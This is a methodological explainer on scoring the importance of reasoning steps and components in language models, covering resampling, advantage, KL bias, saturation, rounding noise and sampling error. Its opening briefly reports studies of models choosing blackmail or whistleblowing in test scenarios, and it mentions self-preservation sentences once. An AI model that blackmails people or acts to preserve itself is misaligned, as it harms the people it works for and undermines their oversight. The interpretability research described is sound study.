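Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text itself at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from another trace are usually off-policy. To compare the two kinds of edit, they inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. For the on-policy edits, they sampled a batch of possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

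Off-policy insertions hardly changed how often the models blackmailed or blew the whistle. On-policy insertions had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In slides for a talk on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence that doesn't fit.

They also checked how the model responded immediately after each insertion, and repeated this check on MATH problems. The table gives the share of insertions after which the model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there.

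| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in context | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The order reversed in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Resampled sentences still had a slightly higher average effect, 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5 against 3.49 for handwritten ones, so each type did better on one of the two measures. The preference for on-policy edits is well supported for decisions like blackmail but not for mathematics.

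A model's continuation depends only on the text before it, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a sampled one with identical wording. The conditions differ in which sentences the experimenter inserts. Sampled sentences may work better because they sound natural or because they respond to the specific plan just before them, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations in any domain.

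### Advantage

KL divergence has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence helped. When there are only two outcomes, a difference in rates can show this. Macar and colleagues used one to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the change in the "yes" rate over groups of similar sentences. On all eight résumés, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview was among the sentences that most favoured a "yes", raising the rate by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Some of that range may be noise, since the uninformative sentence "The candidate is John Smith" had effects from −2.6 to +1.5 points.

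Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply the same idea to problems with many possible answers by scoring each rollout 1 or 0. The score can record whether the final answer is correct, or whether it matches the answer in the original trace. Let V(s) be the expected score when the model continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) the expected score when it continues from s followed by step a. The advantage of the step, a term from reinforcement learning, is

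A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This is an effect Δ in which the model's average continuation takes the place of the ablated condition.

Advantage and KL importance differ when a step moves probability among wrong answers. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.5 both before and after a step, while the probabilities of two wrong answers change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, but the advantage for correctness is zero. KL is the better score if any change in behaviour matters, but advantage is better for measuring a step's effect on success.

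Advantage can also be near zero for a step that the answer logically requires. If the model writes step a with probability π, and Q̄ is the average expected score after all the alternatives, then V = πQ + (1 − π)Q̄. Substituting this into the definition gives

A = (1 − π)(Q − Q̄).

Suppose the model writes a step 95% of the time, and succeeds in 90% of rollouts when it does but only 10% when it writes something else. The gap in success rate, Q − Q̄, is 0.8, but the step's advantage, A, is only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Du and colleagues derive this relation but don't measure the gap, partly because it is hard to decide when two steps count as different. The gap would also be hard to estimate here, since only about five of every 100 rollouts would contain an alternative. Counterfactual importance has the same weakness. When a step's importance varies between problems, an experimenter should therefore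 check how predictable the step was on each, because A can vary with π, the probability of writing the step, even if Q − Q̄ doesn't.

Du and colleagues measured advantage with 50 rollouts per step on 180 mathematics problems, using three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. They also tested the smallest model with thinking mode on, using a subset of the problems. They call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Fifty rollouts are too few to detect a change of that size between two neighbouring steps, so they divided each trace into stretches with a roughly constant success rate and pooled the rollouts within each stretch. This works poorly when the success rate climbs gradually. In simulations where it rose evenly over ten steps, the method singled out one step as consequential 67% of the time.

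Gradual change does occur in real traces. Macar and colleagues took traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer and moved longer and longer portions into prompts without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose slowly over the whole trace. In such cases the reasoning can have a large effect even though no single sentence does.

Consequential steps made up about 2% of the steps that the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote with thinking mode off. They were more common on harder problems. Traces for AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, almost always had at least one, while traces for easier problems often had none. In correct answers with thinking mode off, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be consequential. With thinking mode on, calculation and doubt ranked highest, which differs from the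 results of Bogdan and colleagues. The studies used different models, problems and scores, any of which could explain the difference.

### Judged and measured importance

Resampling is needed because a reader can't reliably tell which steps matter. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. In one step, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change. In a later step, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

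To test this more widely, they used four language models as judges, asking each to rate every step's advantage from the question, the correct answer and the full response. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when consequential steps are ranked above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.02. The labels were noisy, so even importance estimated from half the rollouts scored only about 0.6 against labels from the other half, which makes 0.6 a realistic ceiling. The best judge scored 0.065. Models fine-tuned for the task reached 0.28 to 0.30 on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones. Wrong traces may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer. Larger judges generally did better, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so a stronger model might score higher.

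Nikankin and colleagues found a similar gap when they defined a step's importance by the effect of removing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified steps as removable or not with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Small classifiers trained on the reasoning model's internal activations reached at least 80%, even though the activations were recorded before the model wrote the later steps. These classifiers might help choose which steps to resample, although neither study tested whether activations predict advantage.

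### Why estimated KL is too high

An experimenter has to estimate both answer distributions from counts, and two finite samples almost never match exactly. KL divergence can't be negative, so these chance differences add to the estimate instead of canceling out as they do in a signed score.

Suppose a sentence has no effect, and the model gives K possible answers with probabilities r_1 to r_K whether or not the sentence is there. Let p̂_k be the share of answer k in n rollouts without the sentence, and q̂_k its share in m rollouts with it. When the two shares are close,

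D_KL(p̂ ‖ q̂) ≈ ½ Σ_k (p̂_k − q̂_k)² / r_k.

The squared difference for answer k has an average of r_k(1 − r_k)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by r_k leaves (1 − r_k)(1/n + 1/m). The probabilities sum to 1, so the terms 1 − r_k sum to K − 1, and the expected score is about

(K − 1)(1/n + 1/m) / 2.

With five answers, 50 rollouts left after filtering, and 100 in the other group, this is 4 × 0.03 / 2 = 0.06 nats. The next table keeps these rollout counts and varies the number of answers. Its last column shows the size of the real effect that would produce the same divergence on a problem with two answers.

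| Distinct answers | Expected KL when the sentence has no effect | Equivalent real difference in the rate of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 50% with the sentence, 59% without |
| 5 | 0.06 | 50% with, 67% without |
| 10 | 0.135 | 50% with, 75% without |

A problem with ten answers therefore looks nine times as sensitive as a yes-or-no problem, even when the sentence has no effect on either. Harder problems often produce a wider range of wrong answers, so the bias can also create a false relationship between difficulty and importance. Individual scores vary around these averages, so with five answers, about one sentence in twenty would exceed 0.14 nats by chance, or about seven in a trace of 144 sentences.

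The bias grows quickly when filtering removes most of the rollouts. With five answers and ten surviving rollouts, it is 0.22 nats. The forum post *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* describes a follow-up with 12 rollouts that compared accuracies, which have only two outcomes. With 12 rollouts in each group, the formula gives a bias of 0.08 nats, which filtering would increase.

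This bias affects the earlier findings to different degrees. Bogdan and colleagues report that more rollouts remained after filtering for planning and doubt sentences than for calculation sentences. Small samples should therefore have inflated the calculation scores more, yet those scores were lower. Sentences early in a trace could still get inflated scores, because rollouts reach more distinct answers before the model has settled on one. Counterfactual++ importance is more vulnerable to the bias. If few rollouts stay free of a resilient idea, the small sample inflates the scores of the ideas that are hardest to remove. The low scores for self-preservation are more reliable, because the bias raises scores.

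### Correcting the bias

Shuffling the labels is the most dependable remedy. The experimenter pools the 150 answers from the two groups, deals them at random into groups of 50 and 100, and calculates the KL divergence between them. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of scores to expect for this problem when the sentence has no effect. The average of the shuffled scores estimates the bias, and the 95th percentile gives a threshold for a single sentence. Shuffling uses the problem's own answers and sample sizes, so it also works when some answers are too rare for the formula to be accurate.

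A rare answer can make the estimated divergence infinite, because q̂_k is zero if answer k appears without the sentence but never with it. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses the usual solution, which is to add a constant c to each count in the second group. This gives q̂_k = (m_k + c)/(m + Kc), where m_k is the number of times answer k appears in that group. Smoothing keeps the score finite but can introduce its own bias. Suppose the model gives the same answer in every rollout, with or without the sentence, but the experimenter allows for five possible answers. With c = 1 and m = 100, the estimated share of that answer is 101/105, so the score is ln(105/101) ≈ 0.04 nats even though the two groups are identical. The shuffled scores need the same smoothing as the real one, so that their average includes this bias too.

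Subtracting (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m)/2 is a quicker correction when every answer appears many times in both groups. Some corrected scores will be negative. They should stay that way, because setting them to zero would bring back the upward bias in any average. When the sentence does have an effect, the bias is closer to

(K − 1)/(2n) + (Σ_k p_k/q_k − 1)/(2m),

which is larger if the sentence makes some previously common answer rare. The simple correction then removes too little, although the bias is usually small beside such a large effect.

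More rollouts reduce the bias, but open-ended problems may need a great many. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that the simple estimate from counts is as efficient as any in the long run if the number of possible answers, S, is fixed. When S is large, no estimator is reliable in the worst case unless the sample is larger than about S/ln S, and the second group of rollouts may need to be larger still. It is often better to group the answers in advance, for instance into "correct", "the original wrong answer" and "other", and to use the same groups and numbers of rollouts on every problem so that any remaining bias is similar across problems.

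Advantage avoids the problem because chance differences in either direction average to zero, however many answers there are. The problem returns if the experimenter ranks steps by the absolute value of the advantage. With a true success rate of 50% and groups of 50 and 100 rollouts, a step with no effect would have an average absolute advantage of about 0.07.

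## Choosing what to score and how large a unit to remove

An ablation can greatly reduce a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer. Suppose an experimenter ablates the same unit on two problems, each with two possible answers. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60 on problem 1, and from 0.55 to 0.45 on problem 2. At temperature zero the model gives the more probable answer, so it still gets problem 1 right but now gets problem 2 wrong.

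| Score | Effect on problem 1 | Effect on problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at temperature zero | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Logit difference | 4.19 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence of the ablated distribution from the intact one | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The unit matters only on problem 2 when scored by accuracy, but it matters more on problem 1 by every other score. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Removing the unit lowers the logit difference on problem 1 from ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 to ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all the answers.

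Accuracy over many runs at a temperature of 1 would also reveal the fall on problem 1, from about 99% to about 60%.

### Sign, saturation and sampling

| Score | Has a sign? | Where it saturates | Needs sampled runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | At 0% and 100% | Yes, except at temperature zero |
| Log-probability of the right answer | Yes | Near a probability of 1 | No, if the text before the answer is fixed |
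| Logit difference | Yes | No fixed limit | No, if the text before the answer is fixed |
| KL divergence | No | No upper limit | No for the next token, yes for answers after new reasoning |
| Total variation | No | At 1 | No for the next token, yes for answers after new reasoning |

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on one task where its accuracy was at the minimum and another where it was near the maximum. The model got none of 200 addition questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. In a copying task, it read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. It got 99.5% right. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −7.44 on addition and −0.83 on copying, so an ablation could still lower it on both tasks. A log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of about 0.44, so accuracy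 on copying was almost perfect even though the model typically gave the right word less than half of the probability.

Log-probability also has a ceiling. If an ablation lowers the logit difference between two answers from 9.2 to 4.6, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, and its log-probability falls by only 0.01. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, and when the scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most. One reason is that components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits are also roughly additive.

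The logit difference can mislead in restoration experiments. A corrupted prompt usually makes the model favour a particular wrong answer. If a patch breaks the model, all the answers become about equally likely, which raises the logit difference and looks like partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the right and wrong answers separately.

Plain probability cannot fall below zero, so scoring with it can hide components with negative effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time on corrupted name-completion prompts, the right name started with an average probability of only 0.03. A head with a negative effect could therefore lower the average by at most 0.03. One such head missed their detection threshold when they scored by probability but met it when they scored by logit difference.

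The choice of score can change which tokens appear important. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at different tokens of a subject such as "the Eiffel Tower". The last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that probabilities have the advantage of being comparable between models whose logits have different scales.

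Opposite effects cancel in the mean of a signed score, so the mean can hide many changes on individual items, as studies of compressed models show. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that in 145 of 1,707 evaluations, the compressed model exactly matched the original's accuracy. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the items had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of the items changed in each direction. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, propose reporting the share of such flips and the KL divergence. For an ablation, keeping the effect on each problem shows these changes too, and it preserves their sign.

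Total variation is easier to interpret than KL if the question is how often the model's choice changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of tokens on which the model's top choice changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The corresponding factor for KL varied fourfold across models and texts, so a larger KL did not always mean more changed choices. Estimates of total variation from sampled answers are biased upward for the same reason as estimates of KL.

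### Scoring an answer that the reasoning already states

Log-probability takes little compute to measure after a chain of thought, because the experimenter can keep one trace and score the answer that follows it. But the trace usually states the answer already. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) measured how much this matters in two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and two Qwen-based models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its larger model R1.

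Mishra used mean ablation on each attention head and measured the rise in loss, the negative log-probability. He compared scoring the answer after the reasoning, the reasoning itself, and the answer with the reasoning removed. After the reasoning, the loss on the answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so the models gave the answer a probability of at least 0.996. Removing the reasoning raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65.

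To test whether the choice of tokens mattered in practice, Mishra removed the heads that each score ranked lowest and measured the pruned models' accuracy on more than 500 GSM8K problems. The accuracy difference in the table is the accuracy after pruning by the reasoning-token score minus the accuracy after pruning by the answer score. For each seed, Mishra calculated the scores from a new sample of 128 correct traces.

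| Model | Loss on the answer after reasoning | Heads removed | Seeds | Accuracy cost (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 40 of 336 | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 44 of 336 | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 118 of 784 | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 118 of 784 | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

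Pruning by the answer score instead of the reasoning score lowered performance for every seed in both 1.5B models. Part of the drop came from formatting, since only 56% to 64% of responses had a usable format after pruning by the answer score, compared with over 97% after pruning by the reasoning score. The 7B results are unresolved, with drops of −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points for the three seeds of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

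Saturation probably doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy. The answer score with the reasoning removed doesn't saturate, yet pruning by it left the two 1.5B models 27.6 and 35.9 points less accurate than pruning by the reasoning score. Mishra concludes that the benefit comes from scoring the reasoning. The experiment can't show which of the two answer scores is worse, because pruning by either one probably left accuracy near zero. Mishra pruned each model until pruning by the reasoning score left about half of its original accuracy, so the gap could be at most about 31 points in the first model and 37 in the second. The test also favours the reasoning score, since a pruned model has to write its own reasoning before it answers.

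Another possible explanation was that the answer score gives nearly all the importance to one head and ranks the rest almost at random. The top head had 97% and 99.6% of the total importance in the two DeepSeek models, compared with 26% and 60% in the other two. Before the experiment, Mishra predicted that the models with the most concentrated scores would lose the most accuracy. The rank correlation was −0.80, opposite to the prediction, but this is inconclusive with only four models and two noisy results.

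Mishra also warns against judging a pruned model by its loss on reasoning text instead of its accuracy, but the evidence for this is thin. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pruning by the answer score gave the lower loss but the lower accuracy, and the interval for the accuracy difference includes zero. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends switching from accuracy to continuous scores such as perplexity, which is a function of the loss, because they compare models more reliably. An experimenter can follow both recommendations by measuring small effects with a continuous score and then checking the large ones against accuracy.

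### Scores for reasoning tokens and steps

The same saturation affects studies that ablate the reasoning itself. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on mathematics problems, the largest gain in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence then stayed high to the end of the trace, so later sentences had almost no effect on the score. This jump came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for a Gemma model and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. The same kind of sentence, such as a check of earlier work, could therefore score highly on a problem where it comes before the jump and near zero where it comes after.

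Answer log-probability can still be useful for ranking reasoning tokens. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) scored each token by how much the log-probability of the answer fell when they zeroed the token's internal states. They used 100 MATH solutions and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the models in which Mishra found saturation. Keeping the tokens with the highest scores worked better than keeping random ones. Unlike in Mishra's experiment, removing a reasoning token can remove the statement of the answer, which ends the saturation. As a result, tokens that state the answer also tend to score higher. In an example from Zhao and colleagues that uses a gradient approximation, the most important tokens included the intermediate numbers and the final "$120".

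Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, compared scoring by the log-probability of the answer alone with scoring by the log-probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer together. Under each score, they deleted reasoning tokens one by one, each time choosing the token whose removal lowered the score least. A weaker model trained on the shortened traces did better when the combined score had been used to shorten them. The combined score also separated mathematical symbols from other kinds of token more clearly.

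Scoring the reasoning measures how likely the model is to write one particular trace, including its wording. An ablation that leads the model to an equally good solution by another method will therefore still show an effect. This may happen more often on problems with several good methods, which complicates comparisons across problems. To find out whether the model still reaches the right answer, the experimenter has to let it write new reasoning with and without the ablation and compare accuracy.

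### Effects too small to measure

A continuous score can register very small effects, but some of these are rounding errors. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that a model can return slightly different numbers for the same prompt when the number of prompts processed together changes, because the software may split up the sums differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that these differences can change accuracy in bfloat16, a common format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

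A sham perturbation measures the numerical noise floor. The experimenter makes a change about as small as a rounding error, which should have no real effect, and records how much the score moves. When Mishra did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in bfloat16, the loss on reasoning tokens moved by about 0.0001. The median effect of ablating one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the noise floor.

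Mishra then ablated neurons in groups and compared the rankings from two separate halves of the data.

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups, and the effects also rose above the numerical floor at about 100 neurons. A group of 100 is only about 0.04% of the model's 250,880 neurons.

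The individual effects did not add up to the effect of the group. Mishra tested 50 groups of 100 neurons. Ablating the whole group raised the loss for 45 of them, but the sum of the individual effects was negative for all 50. Mishra attributes this to neurons cancelling one another's effects. A small error shared across neurons could also explain it, because each sum combines 100 measurements that are mostly below the floor. An error of −0.00001 per neuron, a tenth of the floor, would add up to −0.001. Either way, measuring a group's effect requires ablating the whole group.

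The neuron results also rely on estimates that failed the study's own validation check. Mishra estimated individual effects with attribution patching, a gradient approximation, and the estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with real ablations. Some of the disagreement between halves may therefore come from the estimator, and a better one might work with smaller groups. The figure of 100 also comes from one small model on school mathematics, so it isn't a general minimum.

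Attention heads are large enough to measure individually. For all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Huang found a rank correlation of 0.974 between the scores from two halves of the copying data. An experimenter has to remove a head's output before the attention block mixes it with the outputs of the other heads and adds the result to the residual stream. When Huang instead zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, the scores had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

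In a preliminary test, Mishra ablated one head in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because, in a similar test on the 7B version, ablating a randomly chosen head could lower accuracy by 45 points.

Even when a unit's importance is measurable, subtracting another importance score from it can leave a difference no larger than the noise. Mishra tried to isolate heads specific to reasoning by subtracting each head's importance on other text. The new ranking differed from the original by about as much as it differed between halves of the data. For neurons, ablating the top 1% by the subtracted score raised the loss by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by ordinary importance. This suggests that the neurons most important for reasoning were largely those that were important in general.

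### Single tokens, phrases and sentences

Mishra did not ablate tokens, so any rule for them is an inference. Deleting a single token can have an effect far above any numerical floor, as deleting "hard" from "hard-working" did. Removing a larger unit doesn't always have a larger effect. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of the causal structure from all their questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points on average. An experimenter who tests smaller units only within large ones that matter could therefore miss important tokens, especially if they look only at averages.

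It makes more sense to begin with single tokens and delete them together when their separate effects are too small to measure. For a score based on the model's probabilities, the experimenter can run sham perturbations on each problem and use, say, the 95th percentile of their absolute effects as that problem's noise floor. If the floor is 0.002 and deleting any one word of "at most five" changes the log-probability of the answer by 0.001 or less, the effects of the single words can't be distinguished from rounding. Deleting the whole phrase might still have an effect of 0.4. The same can happen with a name that the tokenizer splits into fragments, because the model may recognize the name from the fragments that remain.

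The experimenter should choose the boundaries of phrases and sentences before seeing the effects, and use the same rule on every problem. Otherwise the spread in Δ would partly reflect how much text each deletion removed. A group's effect can also exceed the sum of its parts' separate effects, as with the repeated date earlier. Zhang and Nanda found something similar inside the network. Restoring several neighbouring layers together produced a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects.

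The effect of removing a single token, even when measured reliably, applies only to the context in which it was measured. Singh and Hakkani-Tür found that rankings from the full reasoning trace became poor predictors of which tokens their method would remove once many others were gone. Rankings updated as the trace shrank were better predictors.

Passing the sham test shows only that an effect is larger than rounding error. The effect may still be no larger than that of an arbitrary edit, and it may not reappear in a new set of sampled runs. When the score is accuracy over sampled runs, sampling error is usually far larger than rounding error, so the sham test adds little.

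## Sampling error in the effect measured on one problem

Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is p₁ with the unit intact and p₀ with it ablated, so Δ = p₁ − p₀. An experimenter has to estimate both rates from a limited number of runs. A run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides this variance by n. The intact and ablated runs are independent of each other, so the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated effect:

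SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ],

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of intact and ablated runs. In practice, the experimenter substitutes the observed shares for p₁ and p₀. The table gives the standard error when the unit has no effect.

| Runs per condition | Both rates 0.5 | Both rates 0.9 (or 0.1) | Both rates 0.99 (or 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
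| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true effect about 95% of the time. With 12 runs per condition and rates near 0.5, this margin is about 0.4, so a measured effect of 0.4 is barely distinguishable from zero. With 100 runs per condition, the margin is 0.14, which is small enough to detect the effect of the deletions that Clarke and colleagues found to raise accuracy from 8% to nearly 100%, but too large to confirm a change from 50% to 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

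The error also depends on the problem's success rate. With 100 runs per condition, it is five times as large at a success rate of 0.5 as at 0.99. A unit that does nothing will therefore appear to have larger effects, positive or negative, on problems of medium difficulty.

### When every run succeeds or every run fails

If all 100 runs succeed, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives that condition a standard error of zero. This is wrong, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of succeeding in all 100 runs.

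The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed. If the failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The failure rate could therefore still be about 3% after a hundred runs without a failure, and more than 20% after twelve.

The Wilson interval works for any count. It contains every rate r that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share p̂, with the standard error calculated from r instead of from p̂. Solving for r gives the limits

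[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For no failures in 100 runs, the interval for the failure rate is 0 to 3.7%. The upper limit is a little above 3% mainly because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several intervals on simulated benchmark results with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. When every result is the same, resampling can only produce that result again. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which with a uniform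 prior comes from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. Their conclusion applies at least as well to repeated runs on one problem, because those runs all share a single success rate.

Two Wilson intervals combine into an interval for the effect. If they run from l₁ to u₁ for the intact rate and from l₀ to u₀ for the ablated rate, the limits for Δ are

lower: Δ̂ − √[ (p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p̂₀)² ]
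upper: Δ̂ + √[ (u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₀ − l₀)² ].

Suppose the model succeeds in all 100 intact runs and 95 of 100 ablated runs. The estimated effect is 0.05, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.112. The usual formula gives 0.007 to 0.093, which is too narrow because it treats the intact rate as known. If all 100 runs succeed in both conditions, the interval is −0.037 to 0.037, which doesn't rule out an effect of 3 percentage points.

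### Many effects measured against one baseline

Studies usually compare the ablated runs for every token in a problem with the same set of intact runs. Suppose the model's true accuracy on a problem is 0.80, but it happens to succeed in 88 of 100 intact runs. This adds 0.08 to every token's estimated effect, on top of any error from that token's own ablated runs. A reader could easily mistake this shared error for unusual sensitivity to the problem's wording.

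Let Ȳ be the average score in the intact runs, and let Ȳ_a and Ȳ_b be the averages with token a and token b ablated. The estimated effects are Ȳ − Ȳ_a and Ȳ − Ȳ_b. The only error they share is the error in Ȳ, so their covariance is the variance of Ȳ. If all three averages have the same variance V, each estimated effect has variance 2V, and the correlation between their errors is V/(2V) = 1/2.

Averaging over tokens does not remove the error that the estimates share through the baseline. With 40 tokens that have no effect, an accuracy of 0.80 and 100 runs per condition, the mean of the 40 estimates has a standard error of 0.040. Treating the estimates as independent would give 0.009. The shared error cancels when two tokens on the same problem are compared, because subtracting one effect from the other leaves Ȳ_b − Ȳ_a. Error in the baseline therefore doesn't change the ranking of tokens within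 a problem, but it distorts comparisons with zero and with other problems.

Medical trials have the same difficulty when several treatments share one control group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* (Kudenchuk and Hallstrom, 2008) re-examined a heart-failure trial that compared a drug and an implanted defibrillator with one placebo group. Both treatments looked much worse in the sicker patients than in the healthier ones, which surprised cardiologists because other trials had found that defibrillators helped sicker patients most. But when Kudenchuk and Hallstrom compared the two treatments directly, without the placebo group, the difference between sicker and healthier patients was no longer significant. They concluded that chance variation in the placebo group was the likelier explanation, although they had only the published results. Similarly,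 if nearly every token on one problem seems to matter, the baseline is the first thing to check.

The simplest remedy is to run the baseline more often. With k times as many intact runs as ablated runs per token, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + k) if the intact and ablated success rates are equal. In the 40-token example, 600 intact runs would reduce the baseline's standard error from 0.040 to 0.016 and the correlation from 0.50 to 0.14.

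Giving each token its own baseline removes the correlation but takes many more runs. Sharing only some of the baseline runs reduces the correlation without removing it. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* reports simulations of trials that add a treatment partway through, in which the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.43 when the later start reduced the overlap between the two treatments' control data.

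A separate set of intact runs is essential for the baseline when the original intact runs also decide which problems enter the study. Suppose an experimenter keeps only problems that the model solves in all ten runs. A problem with a true accuracy of 0.80 has an 11% chance of being kept. If those ten runs serve as the baseline, a token with no effect on that problem will appear to have an effect of about 0.20. Fresh intact runs remove this bias. Fresh ablated runs matter too if the experimenter has picked out the tokens with the largest effects.

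When a reasoning trace is resampled, the errors of neighbouring sentences are correlated, because the rollouts that follow one sentence also serve as the baseline for the next. An unusually successful batch makes the first sentence look helpful and the next one harmful. For a signed score such as advantage, the correlation is −1/2 when all the batches have the same variance. An isolated rise followed immediately by an equal fall may therefore come from one lucky batch.

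### Pairing runs by random seed

A random seed determines the random numbers that a sampler uses to pick tokens. If the experimenter uses the same seed for one intact run and one ablated run, luck tends to affect both in the same way, and part of it cancels in the difference:

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

Pairing doesn't change each condition's success rate, so it doesn't bias the estimated effect. It also differs from fixing one seed for the whole study, which Wang called brittle, because the experimenter still averages over many seeds.

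Suppose the model answers yes or no in a single token, and is right 90% of the time when intact and 80% of the time when ablated. If the runs are independent, the difference in score between an intact run and an ablated run has variance 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Many samplers add a random number to each token's log-probability and pick the token with the highest total. If both runs in a pair use the same random numbers, the ablated model is never right when the intact model is wrong. The two scores then differ in only 10% of pairs, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 100 pairs, sharing random numbers reduces the standard error of the mean difference from 0.05 to 0.03.

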